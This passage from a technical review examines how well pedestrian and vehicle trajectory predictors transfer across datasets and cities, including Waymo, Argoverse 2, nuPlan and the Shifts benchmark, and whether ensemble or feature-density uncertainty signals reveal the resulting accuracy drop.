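The constant-velocity model, which predicts a single path, has an average ADE of 0.52 m over the five scenes. SGCN, scored on the best of 20 paths, does worse than this on 19 of the 20 pairs, and T-GNN does worse on 14. The test splits may not be identical, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Training on one small scene seems to have made these networks less accurate than a rule that involves no training. More varied training helps a lot. Social-STGCNN averages 1.22 m over the 20 pairs but 0.44 m in the usual test, where it trains on four scenes.

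Zhao and colleagues asked whether better rules would transfer well. Their system, TrajEvo, uses a language model to write short Python programs that predict pedestrian paths. It starts from the constant-velocity model and scores each program on recorded trajectories. The language model compares better programs with worse ones, combines pairs of them and modifies the best found so far. To help it identify the useful parts of a program, it also receives a count of how often each of the program's 20 predicted paths was closest to the recorded one. A run takes about five minutes and costs about $0.05, and the finished program runs without the language model.

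The program evolved for Zara1 is easy to read. Ten of its 20 paths continue at the person's recent average velocity, with random noise that grows with speed. Five rotate the direction of travel to produce curves, three steer away from neighbours' recent paths, and two show the person slowing down.

The team then tested programs and neural predictors on the Stanford Drone Dataset (SDD). All of them had been developed on ETH/UCY, without any SDD data. The table gives minADE / minFDE from the 2026 version of the paper, with 20 paths for every method except plain constant velocity.

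| Method | ETH/UCY, held-out scene (m) | SDD (pixels) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant velocity | 0.52 / 1.15 | 18.82 / 37.95 |
| Constant velocity with random variation | 0.47 / 1.02 | 16.28 / 31.84 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.31 / 0.52 | 46.84 / 70.71 |
| EigenTrajectory | 0.21 / 0.34 | 14.55 / 25.71 |
| MoFlow | 0.20 / 0.32 | 17.14 / 28.56 |
| TrajEvo | 0.35 / 0.70 | 12.59 / 23.99 |

On ETH/UCY, MoFlow's minADE is 43% lower than TrajEvo's. On SDD it is 36% higher, and slightly worse than that of constant velocity with random variation. Much of what MoFlow learned must therefore have been specific to the ETH/UCY recordings. It overfit to the benchmark, even though each of its tests there used a held-out scene. A short program like TrajEvo's can store far fewer such details. Neural networks don't always fail this way, though. EigenTrajectory is still clearly more accurate than constant velocity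 on SDD, and TrajEvo's minADE there is only 13% lower than EigenTrajectory's, not the "over 20%" that Zhao and colleagues claim against deep learning methods in general.

Different units may explain part of the result. ETH/UCY records positions in metres and SDD in pixels. A network trained on one scale can fail on the other, while a constant-velocity rule, which extends recent motion, works on either. Trajectron++'s error is 2.5 times that of constant velocity, which looks more like a scale mismatch than a failure to model how people walk on a campus.

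### Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross

A vehicle may need to predict only whether a pedestrian will step into the road. In *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022) tested eleven methods for this task on JAAD and PIE, the two sets of dashboard video. Some methods use a single image, some use a stack of images, and others combine images with body pose and the pedestrian's bounding-box position. Every method received the same 16-frame window. They left out the vehicle's own speed because only PIE records it from sensors.

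JAAD is split into two overlapping sets. JAAD-behavior covers 648 pedestrians, mostly people close to crossing, and 62% of them cross. JAAD-all adds every other visible pedestrian, which lowers the share to 19%. In PIE, 28% cross. A model trained on one set can learn the wrong crossing rate for another, although the classes were weighted during training to limit this.

All eleven methods lost accuracy when trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the reverse. Some did worse than random guesses made in proportion to the class frequencies. The only exception to the decline was training on JAAD-all and testing on JAAD-behavior, which barely tests transfer because JAAD-all contains JAAD-behavior. The rankings also changed, and no method was clearly best across datasets. C3D and I3D, two general video networks, did about as well as models designed for crossing prediction.

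To approximate use in varied conditions, Gesnouin and colleagues also averaged the outputs of three copies of each method, one trained on each set. They scored the averaged outputs by AUC, the chance that a random crosser gets a higher score than a random non-crosser. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. VGG16, which uses only the last frame, had the best AUC on JAAD-all (0.76) but scored 0.52 on PIE. SingleRNN had the best AUC on PIE (0.78) but only 0.66 on JAAD-all. This test is easier than pure transfer because at least one of the three copies was trained on the target set.

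Accuracy was also a poor guide to calibration. The team grouped predictions by confidence and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The expected calibration error is the weighted average of these gaps, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap. On JAAD-all, ResNet and PCPA had almost the same AUC (0.63 and 0.64), but their expected errors were 0.04 and 0.12. ResNet's maximum error was higher, however, at 0.44 against 0.28, so which model is better calibrated can depend on the measure used.

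I3D networks pre-trained on Sports1M, a large collection of sports clips, performed better than those that started from random weights. When training and test data came from the same dataset, pre-training cut the average expected calibration error from 0.166 to 0.074 and raised the AUC on PIE from 0.55 to 0.72. With the averaged copies, it reduced the calibration error much less, from 0.096 to 0.077.

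Methods designed to improve calibration were not all reliable either. Temperature scaling, which rescales a model's confidence using a validation set, had the lowest average calibration error on matched data (0.042), but its error doubled to 0.085 with the averaged copies. For a network with a probability distribution over its last-layer weights, the error fell from 0.070 to 0.042, the lowest in the mixed test. Averaging several models can itself change calibration, so this result is promising but does not prove that such layers stay calibrated in a new city.

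## Experiments that isolate the causes

Instead of swapping whole datasets, a few experiments hold most conditions fixed and vary one or two.

### A new city within one dataset

Feng and colleagues tested the effect of location within nuPlan, which kept the data format and collection process the same. They trained a separate version of AutoBot, the smallest of their three models, on 10,000 samples from each of three cities, then tested each version in all three. They measured prediction error with brier-minFDE.

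| Trained on | Tested on Pittsburgh | Tested on Boston | Tested on Singapore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

In every column, the model trained in that city performs best. On Pittsburgh data, the Boston model's error is 71% higher than the Pittsburgh model's, and the Singapore model's is about twice as high. The three training sets are the same size, so the amount of data can't explain these differences.

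Models trained in Singapore do worst on average, which Feng and colleagues attribute to driving on the left there. That is probably part of the reason, but Boston and Pittsburgh both drive on the right, and a Boston model still loses 1.7 in Pittsburgh compared with a model trained there. A Singapore model loses only 1.3 in Boston. A Pittsburgh model loses just 0.5 in Boston, so the loss between two cities also depends heavily on which one the model was trained in. Local habits, such as Pittsburgh's custom for left turns, may contribute, but the experiment can't separate habits from road layout. Mirroring the Singapore scenes so that everyone drives on the right would directly test how much the side of the road matters.

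### Amount and variety of data

Models trained on Waymo transferred best in the full comparison between datasets, but Waymo also had by far the most trajectories. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with AutoBot and 30,000 random samples from each dataset. The scores are again brier-minFDE.

| Trained on 30,000 samples from | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo | Average |
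| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 4.42 | 4.04 | 3.22 | 3.89 |
| Argoverse 2 | 4.67 | 2.90 | 5.07 | 4.21 |
| nuScenes | 3.38 | 4.48 | 6.88 | 4.91 |

Training on Waymo still gives the best average score. The averages are slightly misleading because each includes the dataset's score on its own test set, but Waymo also gives better results than another dataset when neither is the source of the test set. Lower scores are better. On the nuScenes test set, training on Waymo gives 4.42, compared with 4.67 for Argoverse 2, and on the Argoverse 2 test set it gives 4.04, compared with 4.48 for nuScenes.

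The gaps between datasets are not much larger than those between cities. A transferred model scores on average about 1.8 worse than a model trained on the target across the six dataset pairs, and about 1.5 worse across the six city pairs in nuPlan. The comparison is rough because the test cases and sample sizes differ, but it suggests that a change of place could account for a good part of the accuracy drop between datasets.

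The amount of training data also matters. Training AutoBot on 1.8 million Waymo trajectories instead of 30,000 reduces its error by 16% on nuScenes and 20% on Argoverse 2. On nuScenes, the error gap between it and the model trained on nuScenes shrinks from 1.04 to 0.37. Much of Waymo's strong performance on nuScenes in the full comparison therefore came from the quantity of its data.

Feng and colleagues attribute the advantage that Waymo keeps at equal dataset size to its variety. Straight driving accounts for 54% to 68% of the trajectories in the three datasets, but left and right turns are about twice as common in Waymo as in the other two. A Kalman filter that extrapolates past motion predicts a final position within 10 m of the true one in about 24% of Waymo cases, 42% of nuScenes cases and 46% of Argoverse 2 cases. Training on Waymo therefore exposes a model to far more situations in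 which it has to use the map and the surrounding traffic.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the diversity of the training data independently. Argoverse 2 has slightly more easy cases than nuScenes and still transfers better, so the share of easy cases can't fully explain the difference. The datasets also differ in coverage, even with equal sample counts. The 30,000 nuScenes samples are nearly all the vehicle trajectories in that dataset and come from 5.5 hours of driving, while the Waymo samples come from 574 hours and probably include many more distinct places. A better test would be to train on a subset of Waymo with the same mix of turns and difficulty as nuScenes.

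### Polynomials instead of points

Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, kept the data fixed and varied the model. Their idea was to restrict what a predictor can express, which leaves it less room to learn the quirks of one dataset. Most predictors read and write paths as lists of points. Their model, called Everything Polynomial or EP, describes past motion, lanes and forecasts as smooth curves:

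x(τ) = Σ wₙ · C(N, n) · τⁿ · (1 − τ)^(N − n), summed over n = 0 to N

Here τ runs from 0 at the start of the curve to 1 at the end, C(N, n) is the binomial coefficient, and each wₙ is a control point, a 2D position that pulls the curve towards it. With N = 5, six control points replace the 50 positions in a 5 s history. Lane curves use N = 3. For a forecast, the network outputs the position, velocity and acceleration 3 s and 6 s ahead, and EP computes the curve with N = 6 that matches those values and starts from the current position.

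Such a curve can't reproduce every jitter in a recording, but it loses little real motion. Yao's doctoral thesis, *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026), extends this work. It fitted 8 s vehicle tracks from Waymo with curves of N = 6, and the average error was 3.7 cm along the direction of travel and 1.6 cm across it. Polynomials also reduce one mismatch between the maps. Argoverse 2 stores a straight lane segment as its two endpoints, while Waymo also stores points between them, and both become the same kind of curve.

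Yao and colleagues compared EP, which has about 345,000 parameters, with two point-based models, Forecast-MAE (1.9 million) and QCNet (7.6 million). They also varied how each model learned from the other road users in a scene. Benchmarks usually score only selected road users, called focal agents, but the recordings include the movements of the others too. A model can be trained on the focal agents alone, trained to predict one path for each of the other road users (as Forecast-MAE is), or trained to predict six paths for each, exactly as for the focal agent (as QCNet is).

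To test transfer, the team used a 5 s history for both datasets and scored only the next 4.1 s. They kept lane centrelines and crosswalks but dropped lane boundaries and junction labels. Each scene had one focal agent, which was never the recording vehicle and was visible throughout. All the models in the table below were trained on Argoverse 2. The scores are minADE in metres, and the subscript gives the number of predicted paths.

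| Model | Paths per non-focal agent in training | Argoverse 2, minADE₁ | Waymo, minADE₁ | Waymo, minADE₆ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QCNet | None | 0.998 | 1.631 | 0.661 |
| Forecast-MAE | None | 1.072 | 1.741 | 0.733 |
| EP | None | 1.101 | 1.361 | 0.626 |
| Forecast-MAE | One | 0.989 | 1.744 | 0.718 |
| EP-F | One | 1.082 | 1.316 | 0.608 |
| QCNet | Six | 0.902 | 1.315 | 0.516 |
| EP-Q | Six | 1.161 | 1.139 | 0.530 |

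Among models that use non-focal agents in the same way, the polynomial one always has the highest single-path error on Argoverse 2 and the lowest on Waymo. EP-Q has the worst single-path score of all the models on Argoverse 2 and the best on Waymo. Choosing a model by its Argoverse 2 score would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one for Waymo, at least for a planner that uses only one path. But with six paths, the standard QCNet is still slightly more accurate than EP-Q on Waymo, especially at the endpoint, where minFDE₆ is 1.02 m for QCNet and 1.15 m for EP-Q.

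Yao and colleagues shrank QCNet to 413,000 parameters and Forecast-MAE to 313,000, and EP still lost less accuracy on Waymo than either, so EP's small size alone does not explain its smaller loss. But the networks differ in other ways, so a cleaner test would feed lists of points into EP's own network. EP may also have benefited from information about the target dataset. According to Yao, the filter that turns recorded positions into curves uses noise levels and motion statistics estimated separately for each dataset. If EP used Waymo's values when it was tested on Waymo, it had a small advantage over the other models.

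Training on every road user as if it were the focal agent helped as much as polynomials did, at least in this direction. It cut QCNet's single-path error on Waymo from 1.631 m to 1.315 m. This result isolates the cause fairly well because the team changed only which road users counted in QCNet's training loss. EP improved from 1.361 m to 1.139 m, but the switch also changed its coordinate system. Predicting only one path for each non-focal agent barely helped either model. Full training on every agent probably helped more because it makes a model depend less on each dataset's rules for selecting focal agents.

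More training examples don't always help. With mirrored copies of the Argoverse 2 scenes added to the training data, EP-F's single-path endpoint error fell from 2.56 m to 2.50 m on Argoverse 2 but rose from 3.45 m to 3.53 m on Waymo. The differences are small. Mirroring turns left turns into right turns, but it also puts traffic on the left side of the road, and both datasets come from the US, where traffic keeps right.

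### The same models in the other direction

*Beyond In-Distribution Performance* reversed the test by training on 472,235 Waymo scenes instead of 199,908 Argoverse 2 scenes. The additional training data was expected to make every model more robust. Yao later reran parts of the experiment, and the table gives the minADE₁ figures from the thesis, in metres.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
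| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QCNet | Argoverse 2 | 0.902 | 1.315 |
| QCNet | Waymo | 1.659 | 0.823 |
| Forecast-MAE | Argoverse 2 | 0.989 | 1.744 |
| Forecast-MAE | Waymo | 1.614 | 0.889 |
| EP-F | Argoverse 2 | 1.082 | 1.316 |
| EP-F | Waymo | 1.524 | 0.826 |
| EP-Q | Argoverse 2 | 1.161 | 1.139 |
| EP-Q | Waymo | 1.464 | 0.821 |

EP-Q is again the best transferred model, but its error rises by 0.643 m when transferred from Waymo to Argoverse 2, whereas it fell by 0.022 m in the opposite direction. QCNet's error rises by 0.836 m, compared with 0.413 m in the opposite direction. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* concludes that models trained on the larger dataset were less robust.

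Treating every agent like the focal agent also helped less consistently. It reduced the rise in EP's minADE₆ from 0.310 m to 0.252 m, but QCNet's rise was slightly larger with it (0.330 m) than without it (0.325 m).

QCNet's Waymo results come from truncated scenes. Waymo's maps have more lanes and more points, and QCNet ran out of memory on a cluster with 192 GB, so the team cut each scene to the nearest 50 road users and 80 map elements. Yao raised the map limit to 150, the same as EP's. This reduced the rise in QCNet's minADE₆ only from 0.351 m to 0.330 m, so the tighter map limit was not the main cause of the rise. But QCNet had trained on full scenes in the Argoverse 2 experiment, and it is unknown how it would have done with full Waymo scenes.

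### Differences in how datasets record traffic

The length of the observed history can affect accuracy by itself. *How many Observations are Enough?* (2022) reports that predictors trained on a fixed number of past positions get much worse when given even one fewer. The paper calls this the length-shift problem and finds it in several architectures. Training on a mixture of lengths did not help, apparently because the models learned average features that suited no particular length.

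Xu and Fu's FlexiLength Network (2024) is one response to length shift. As *Adaptive Output Steps* (2025) describes it, the network trains on histories of different lengths and learns features meant to stay the same across them. It doesn't adjust how far ahead the model predicts. Length shift would affect a model trained on Waymo's 1 s histories and then given Argoverse 2's 5 s histories. It can't explain the gaps in the two comparisons above, because both teams used the same history length for training and testing.

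The nominal time step also can't explain the gaps between Argoverse 2 and Waymo, since both record at 10 Hz. A transfer from nuScenes at 2 Hz to Lyft at 10 Hz changes the time step, but also the place and the labels. The stated rate isn't always reliable. Yao found that 23% of the trajectories in the first Argoverse dataset deviate from it, and that tracks labelled as 5 s long last between 4.8 s and 25.6 s. This is one reason the thesis leaves that dataset out of its transfer tests.

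Tracking noise also differs between datasets. Yao estimated it by assuming that each recorded track is a smooth polynomial plus random measurement error, then searching for the noise level and distribution of curves that together make the recorded tracks most probable. For a vehicle 20 m away, one component of the estimated noise has a standard deviation of 17.6 cm in the first Argoverse, 6.2 cm in Argoverse 2 and 2.7 cm in Waymo. A filter for physically implausible jumps rejected 6.8% of vehicle tracks in the first Argoverse, 0.9% in Argoverse 2 and 0.05% in Waymo, not counting points that Waymo marks as invalid.

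A few centimetres of noise in the positions can matter even when forecasts are off by a metre, because the noise also distorts the apparent speed. An error of 0.1 m/s in speed grows to 0.41 m over a 4.1 s forecast. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* suggests that polynomials and training on all road users help a model trained on noisy data and tested on clean data, but help much less when the model is trained on clean data and tested on noisy data. This is reasonable, and researchers could check it by adding noise to Waymo until it is as noisy as Argoverse 2, which Yao leaves to future work.

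There is less evidence on map labels. Removing lane boundaries and junction labels from Argoverse 2 made little difference to QCNet's accuracy on that dataset, and Forecast-MAE never used them. These results show that the models can work without those labels, but not what happens when a model trained to rely on them is tested on a dataset that lacks them. Waymo's lane segments are also longer and more sharply curved, and no experiment here varies map geometry alone.

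### Is Waymo a good or a bad training source?

Feng and colleagues find that Waymo is the best dataset to train on for transfer, while *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* finds that Waymo-trained models generalise worse. These findings seem to conflict, but the set-ups differ in several ways.

| | Feng and colleagues | Yao and colleagues and the follow-up work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History | 2 s | 5 s |
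| Forecast scored | 6 s | 4.1 s |
| Road users predicted | Vehicles that each dataset selects | One fully visible road user per scene |
| Gap emphasised | Different models on one test set | One model on two test sets |

The last row explains most of the clash. EP-Q's changes of −0.022 m and +0.643 m compare one trained model's scores on two different test sets, and the Waymo test is easier in this set-up. When EP-Q trains and tests on the same dataset, its error is 1.161 m on Argoverse 2 and 0.821 m on Waymo, a difference of 0.340 m. That difference makes transfer to Waymo look better and transfer to Argoverse 2 look worse:

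- Argoverse 2 to Waymo: +0.318 − 0.340 = −0.022 m
- Waymo to Argoverse 2: +0.303 + 0.340 = +0.643 m

The first number in each sum is the penalty for training EP-Q on the other dataset instead of the target, and it is almost the same in both directions. The other models can be compared in the same way, using minADE₁ in metres.

| Model | Penalty on Waymo for training on Argoverse 2 | Penalty on Argoverse 2 for training on Waymo |
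| --- | --- | --- |
| EP-Q | 0.318 | 0.303 |
| EP-F | 0.490 | 0.442 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.855 | 0.625 |
| QCNet | 0.492 | 0.757 |

The Waymo-trained version has the smaller penalty for three of the four models. The exception is QCNet, which had to be trained on truncated Waymo scenes. These results therefore give little reason to think that Waymo is a worse source than Argoverse 2.

These results don't prove that Waymo is a better training source than Argoverse 2. The Waymo-trained reference models had 2.4 times as much data as the Argoverse 2 ones. They also trained on the same 4.1 s forecasts that the test scored, while the Argoverse 2 models trained on 6 s forecasts. Both differences could inflate the penalties on Waymo. The experiment also didn't compare the two sources on a third dataset. Feng and colleagues did so on nuScenes, where Waymo-trained models led by only 0.25 in brier-minFDE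 at equal sample size.

One conclusion from *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* still holds under this measure. A larger dataset from elsewhere did not make up for the lack of target data. On Argoverse 2, the models trained on Waymo are 26% to 84% worse than those trained on Argoverse 2, despite having more than twice as much training data.

The choice of measure makes much less difference to the results of Feng and colleagues, because their two home scores are nearly equal (2.08 on Argoverse 2 and 2.13 on Waymo for MTR). The long history is probably one reason Waymo is so much easier in the other set-up. Waymo's creators favoured road users that turn or change speed after the original history of about 1 s. If the forecast starts at 5 s instead, part of the manoeuvre may already be over.

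*Beyond In-Distribution Performance* checked this by dividing each road user's movement over the next 4.1 s by the distance it would have covered at constant speed. A road user who continues straight at the same speed scores 1 forwards and 0 sideways. The scores spread out more when the forecast starts at 1.1 s than when it starts at 5 s, so the longer history makes the Waymo task easier. It may also make Waymo a poorer training set, because the part to be predicted contains fewer difficult manoeuvres. None of these studies trained the same model with both history lengths and compared how well it transferred.

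The mix of road users could also affect how errors compare across datasets. Pedestrians and cyclists make up about 14% of the road users marked for prediction in Waymo's training data, compared with 9% in Argoverse 2. They usually move more slowly than cars, so prediction errors for them tend to be smaller in metres. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring only vehicles in their main tests.

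Tuning is another untested explanation. Yao notes that all the models in the thesis kept settings chosen for Argoverse 2, even when trained on Waymo. Feng and colleagues also kept each model's original settings, but MTR had won the 2022 Waymo challenge, so its settings may favour Waymo. Running both sets of models with the same history, forecast length and road users, and retuning each one for its training set, would show whether the results still disagree.

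## Whether a predictor's uncertainty reveals the drop

Every error in the sections above came from comparing forecasts with a recorded future. A car in a new city has no such record when it makes a forecast, so it needs some other sign that the forecast may be poor. The usual candidate is the model's own uncertainty. Three properties would make it useful there, and a test of one says little about the others:

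- It detects the shift, meaning that it is higher on target data than on source data.
- It ranks errors, meaning that the more uncertain forecasts on target data have the larger errors.
- It is calibrated on target data, not only on source data.

If a model's uncertainty doubled for every scene in Tel Aviv, the change of city would be detectable, but the doubling wouldn't show which forecasts there were poor. Uncertainty that grew only with a car's speed could rank errors well in two cities without distinguishing the cities. Multiplying every uncertainty by ten would leave the detection of a new city and the ranking of errors unchanged but ruin the calibration.

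### How to get an uncertainty signal

The standard signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to agree where training data were plentiful but can differ where examples were scarce. A version that takes less computation, dropout, runs one network several times with different parts switched off at random.

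Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024), in *Stochasticity in Motion*, divide an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Total entropy, the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction, estimates all the uncertainty. Expected entropy, the average of the individual networks' entropies, estimates only the aleatoric part, so the difference between the two, called mutual information, estimates the epistemic part. The table shows two networks forecasting whether a car will turn left or right, with entropy in bits.

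| Network A, chance of left | Network B, chance of left | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The averaged prediction is 50% in every row, so the total uncertainty can't be used to tell the cases apart. In the top row, both networks give the turn a probability of about 50%, and more data may not help. In the bottom row, the networks make opposing predictions, and more data should resolve the disagreement.

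Real forecasts are of positions rather than two options, so Distelzweig and colleagues fit a mixture of Gaussians to each network's predicted endpoints. They then draw samples from the mixtures and estimate each entropy as the average of −log(density) over the samples.

Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, use a simpler measure. They train five copies of GRIP++, a graph network that outputs one path per road user. At each time step, they treat the five predicted positions as a Gaussian distribution with standard deviations σx and σy. They then average its entropy, ln 2π + 1 + ln(σx σy), over the forecast. Because each copy gives only one path, the measure reflects only disagreement between the copies.

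Other work expresses uncertainty as a single score. *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (2022) follows the Shifts benchmark. It computes a certainty for each predicted path from its log-likelihood, averages the certainties of the top few paths, and reverses the sign to get an uncertainty score. This score can be high because the driver could plausibly take several paths or because the scene differs from the training data, and it doesn't distinguish between the two.

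Running five networks takes five times as much computing time as running one. To avoid this, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, start from HiVT*, their version of a published transformer predictor. Its encoder describes each road user with 128 numbers. They train the predictor, freeze it and add two small modules that read those numbers.

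One module measures feature density by fitting a mixture of six Gaussians, q, to the encodings h of the training data. Its score for a new case is −log q(h), so a high score means the encoding was rare in training. The other module is an error-regression network, which learns to predict the logarithm of the forecast's error. Together they add 0.14 ms, about 5%, to the time each forecast takes. The error network learns from known errors on the source data, so in a new city it has to extrapolate.

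A Gaussian-process output layer also gives uncertainty from one run. A Gaussian process predicts a value for each input, along with a variance that grows with distance from the training examples. With a single noise-free training example and the common squared-exponential kernel, the variance at distance d is 1 − exp(−d²), which is 0.22 at d = 0.5 and 0.98 at d = 2. In trajectory prediction, the distance is between encodings of scenes, so the method works only if the encoder keeps different scenes apart. Designers therefore limit how strongly each layer can stretch its input, a technique called spectral normalisation.

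In an early study of both uncertainty and transfer between datasets, *Uncertainty estimation for Cross-dataset performance in Trajectory prediction* (2022), Gilles, Sabatini and colleagues tested two leading predictors on Argoverse, nuScenes, INTERACTION and Shifts. They proposed an uncertainty estimate and report that it can improve performance across datasets. Wiederer and colleagues describe the estimate as the integral of the predicted heatmap, a grid that scores each patch of ground as a possible endpoint. If the scores don't have to add up to 1, their total presumably grows when many patches look plausible.

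### What the Shifts benchmark tests

In the vehicle part of Shifts, Malinin and colleagues took all the training scenes from Moscow, in weather without rain or snow. The shifted scenes include precipitation and come from other places. The development set, which teams use to choose their settings, also contains shifted scenes from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin. Those in the evaluation set are from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, so teams cannot tune a method to the shifted cities on which it will be scored.

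Every baseline is less accurate on the shifted scenes. The main measure is weighted ADE, which averages the ADE of all the predicted paths, weighted by their probabilities. For a single network trained to imitate recorded drivers, it is 1.10 m on matched evaluation scenes and 1.41 m on shifted ones. An ensemble of five such networks has lower errors, 1.03 m and 1.30 m, but the proportional increase is almost as large. HiVT* scores 1.03 m and 1.23 m. None of these models has a counterpart trained in Tel Aviv or Ann Arbor, so part of the increase may be due to the shifted scenes being harder.

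The benchmark measures detection with AUC, as in the crossing tests. Here, AUC is the probability that a random shifted scene gets a higher uncertainty than a random matched one.

To test how well uncertainty ranks forecasts by error, Malinin and colleagues use an error-retention curve. They replace the model's forecasts with the true paths, starting with the most uncertain, and track the average error. This simulates a system that refers its most uncertain cases to a human. Suppose four forecasts have errors of 6, 2, 1 and 1 m. The table gives the average error in metres as the share of the model's own forecasts falls.

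| Order of replacement | 100% kept | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% | Area under curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 2, 1, 1 (perfect) | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2, 6, 1, 1 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Random, on average | 2.50 | 1.88 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1, 1, 2, 6 (reversed) | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.75 |

A smaller area is better. Swapping the two largest errors loses half of the gap between random and perfect order.

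The area depends on the model's accuracy as well as its ranking, since halving every error would halve the area too. A model can therefore have a smaller area without having a better uncertainty ranking. Two entrants to the Shifts challenge, VNT and ViT, have areas of 0.327 and 0.455, but the difference comes entirely from VNT's smaller errors. A random order would give an area equal to half of each model's mean error, or 0.663 for VNT and 0.925 for ViT, and each model's uncertainty reduces that area by 51%.

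### Good at ranking errors, poor at recognising a new place

Wiederer and colleagues avoid that problem by computing several signals for the same predictor, HiVT*. The last column of the table below shows how far each signal moves the area from its random value (0.536) towards its perfect value (0.190).

| Signal | AUC for detecting shift | Retention area | Share of the possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
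| Spread of the predictor's own output | 50.3% | 0.244 | 84% |
| Average confidence of the paths | 54.6% | 0.440 | 28% |
| Gaussian-process variance | 52.6% | 0.265 | 78% |
| Error regression | 52.3% | 0.232 | 88% |
| Feature density | 56.8% | 0.440 | 28% |

Error regression ranks errors best but detects shift at close to chance level. Feature density detects shift best but ties for worst at ranking errors, so Wiederer and colleagues use both modules. The separate error network adds little to what the predictor already provides, though, since the spread of HiVT*'s own output gives an area only 5% larger.

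The shift also does little to weaken the ranking of errors. For error regression, the area is 43% of the random level on matched scenes and 44% on shifted ones. Feature density ranks errors somewhat better on shifted scenes, where the area is 75% of the random level, than on matched ones, where it is 85%. This would make sense if unfamiliarity causes more of the errors on shifted scenes.

Part of the ranking success probably comes from the choice of error metric. Weighted ADE counts the error of every path the model predicts, so it is large whenever the paths lie far apart. If two equally likely paths are 10 m apart on average, the weighted ADE is at least 5 m whichever one the car takes. A signal can predict this part of the error from the forecast alone, even if it doesn't measure how well the model fits the scene. The ranking might be weaker for minADE, which counts only the path with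 the lowest error.

Distelzweig and colleagues do use minADE, with five paths, and they find a weaker link between uncertainty and error. On unaltered nuScenes data, the correlation between total entropy and error is 0.38 for an ensemble of three different predictors, so entropy accounts for about 14% of the variation in error. For single networks, which have no epistemic part, the correlation ranges from 0.15 to 0.27. In the ensemble, expected entropy correlates more strongly with error (0.36) than mutual information does (0.28), so most of the ensemble's ability to predict errors comes from recognising situations with several plausible outcomes. These correlations aren't directly comparable with retention areas, but they are a reason for caution about the 88%.

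The detection scores are all poor. Malinin and colleagues' baselines range from 49.2% to 52.8%, with the ensembles doing slightly worse than the single networks. Wiederer and colleagues' best result is 59.3%, for a version of HiVT* with a fixed output spread. They describe their improvement over earlier methods as significant, but a car relying on this signal would still get about two in five such comparisons wrong.

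Malinin and colleagues suggest that their scores fail because all the scenes, matched or shifted, contain a lot of aleatoric uncertainty. Results from the weather part of Shifts support this. An ensemble of ten models forecasts temperature, and the shifted data come from other climates and seasons. Total variance detects the shift with an AUC of 66%, while a measure of disagreement between the models reaches 80%, though total variance is slightly better at identifying bad forecasts. Measuring disagreement separately might therefore help detect shift in the driving data as well, although a change from temperate to polar climates is probably easier to detect than a change from Moscow to Tel Aviv.

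A low AUC also partly reflects how the test labels scenes. It counts a scene as shifted based on where and in what weather a car recorded it. Many of the Tel Aviv scenes must show someone driving straight along an ordinary road, and a model that forecasts those accurately with low uncertainty is behaving well. Malinin and colleagues make the same point, which is why they score errors and uncertainty together. Even an ideal signal for a planner would score below 100%, though nobody knows by how much.

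### Larger changes are easier to notice

Disagreement does seem to rise in the more severe tests. Shao and colleagues trained an ensemble on each of six intersections (a signalised one in Tianjin, four unsignalised ones in the US and a signalised one in Bulgaria) and tested it on all six, forecasting 3 s ahead. On the Tianjin data, a single network trained there has an ADE of 0.41 m, and networks trained elsewhere have errors 95% to 265% higher. Averaging five networks reduces the worst of these errors from about 1.48 m to 1.25 m, still more than three times the error of an ensemble trained in Tianjin.

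The ensembles' entropy was higher where the change of intersection had increased the error, which is evidence that disagreement detects shift, at least when averaged over a whole dataset. But within the Tianjin data, where nothing had shifted, a road user's current speed influenced the entropy more than any other feature. Two of the US intersections have faster traffic, so entropy would probably be higher there even if the ensemble had been trained on plenty of similar scenes. As with errors, it is safer to compare entropy at a single test intersection, between models trained in different places.

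Distelzweig and colleagues created shifts in the nuScenes inputs by reversing or shuffling the target vehicle's history, setting half of every vehicle's history to zero, or deleting three-quarters of the lanes. For their mixed ensemble, the median mutual information was above the upper quartile for the original data in every condition except the zeroed history, where it exceeded only the original median. Expected entropy rose too, but they conclude that mutual information identifies the altered scenes most reliably.

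These alterations imitate faulty perception more than a new city. Putting a car's past positions in random order creates a physically impossible path, so it is unsurprising that three networks disagree about where the car will go next. The alterations also tended to weaken the link between uncertainty and error, although they strengthened it in some cases. The mixed ensemble's total entropy remained a better guide to error than a single network's in every condition.

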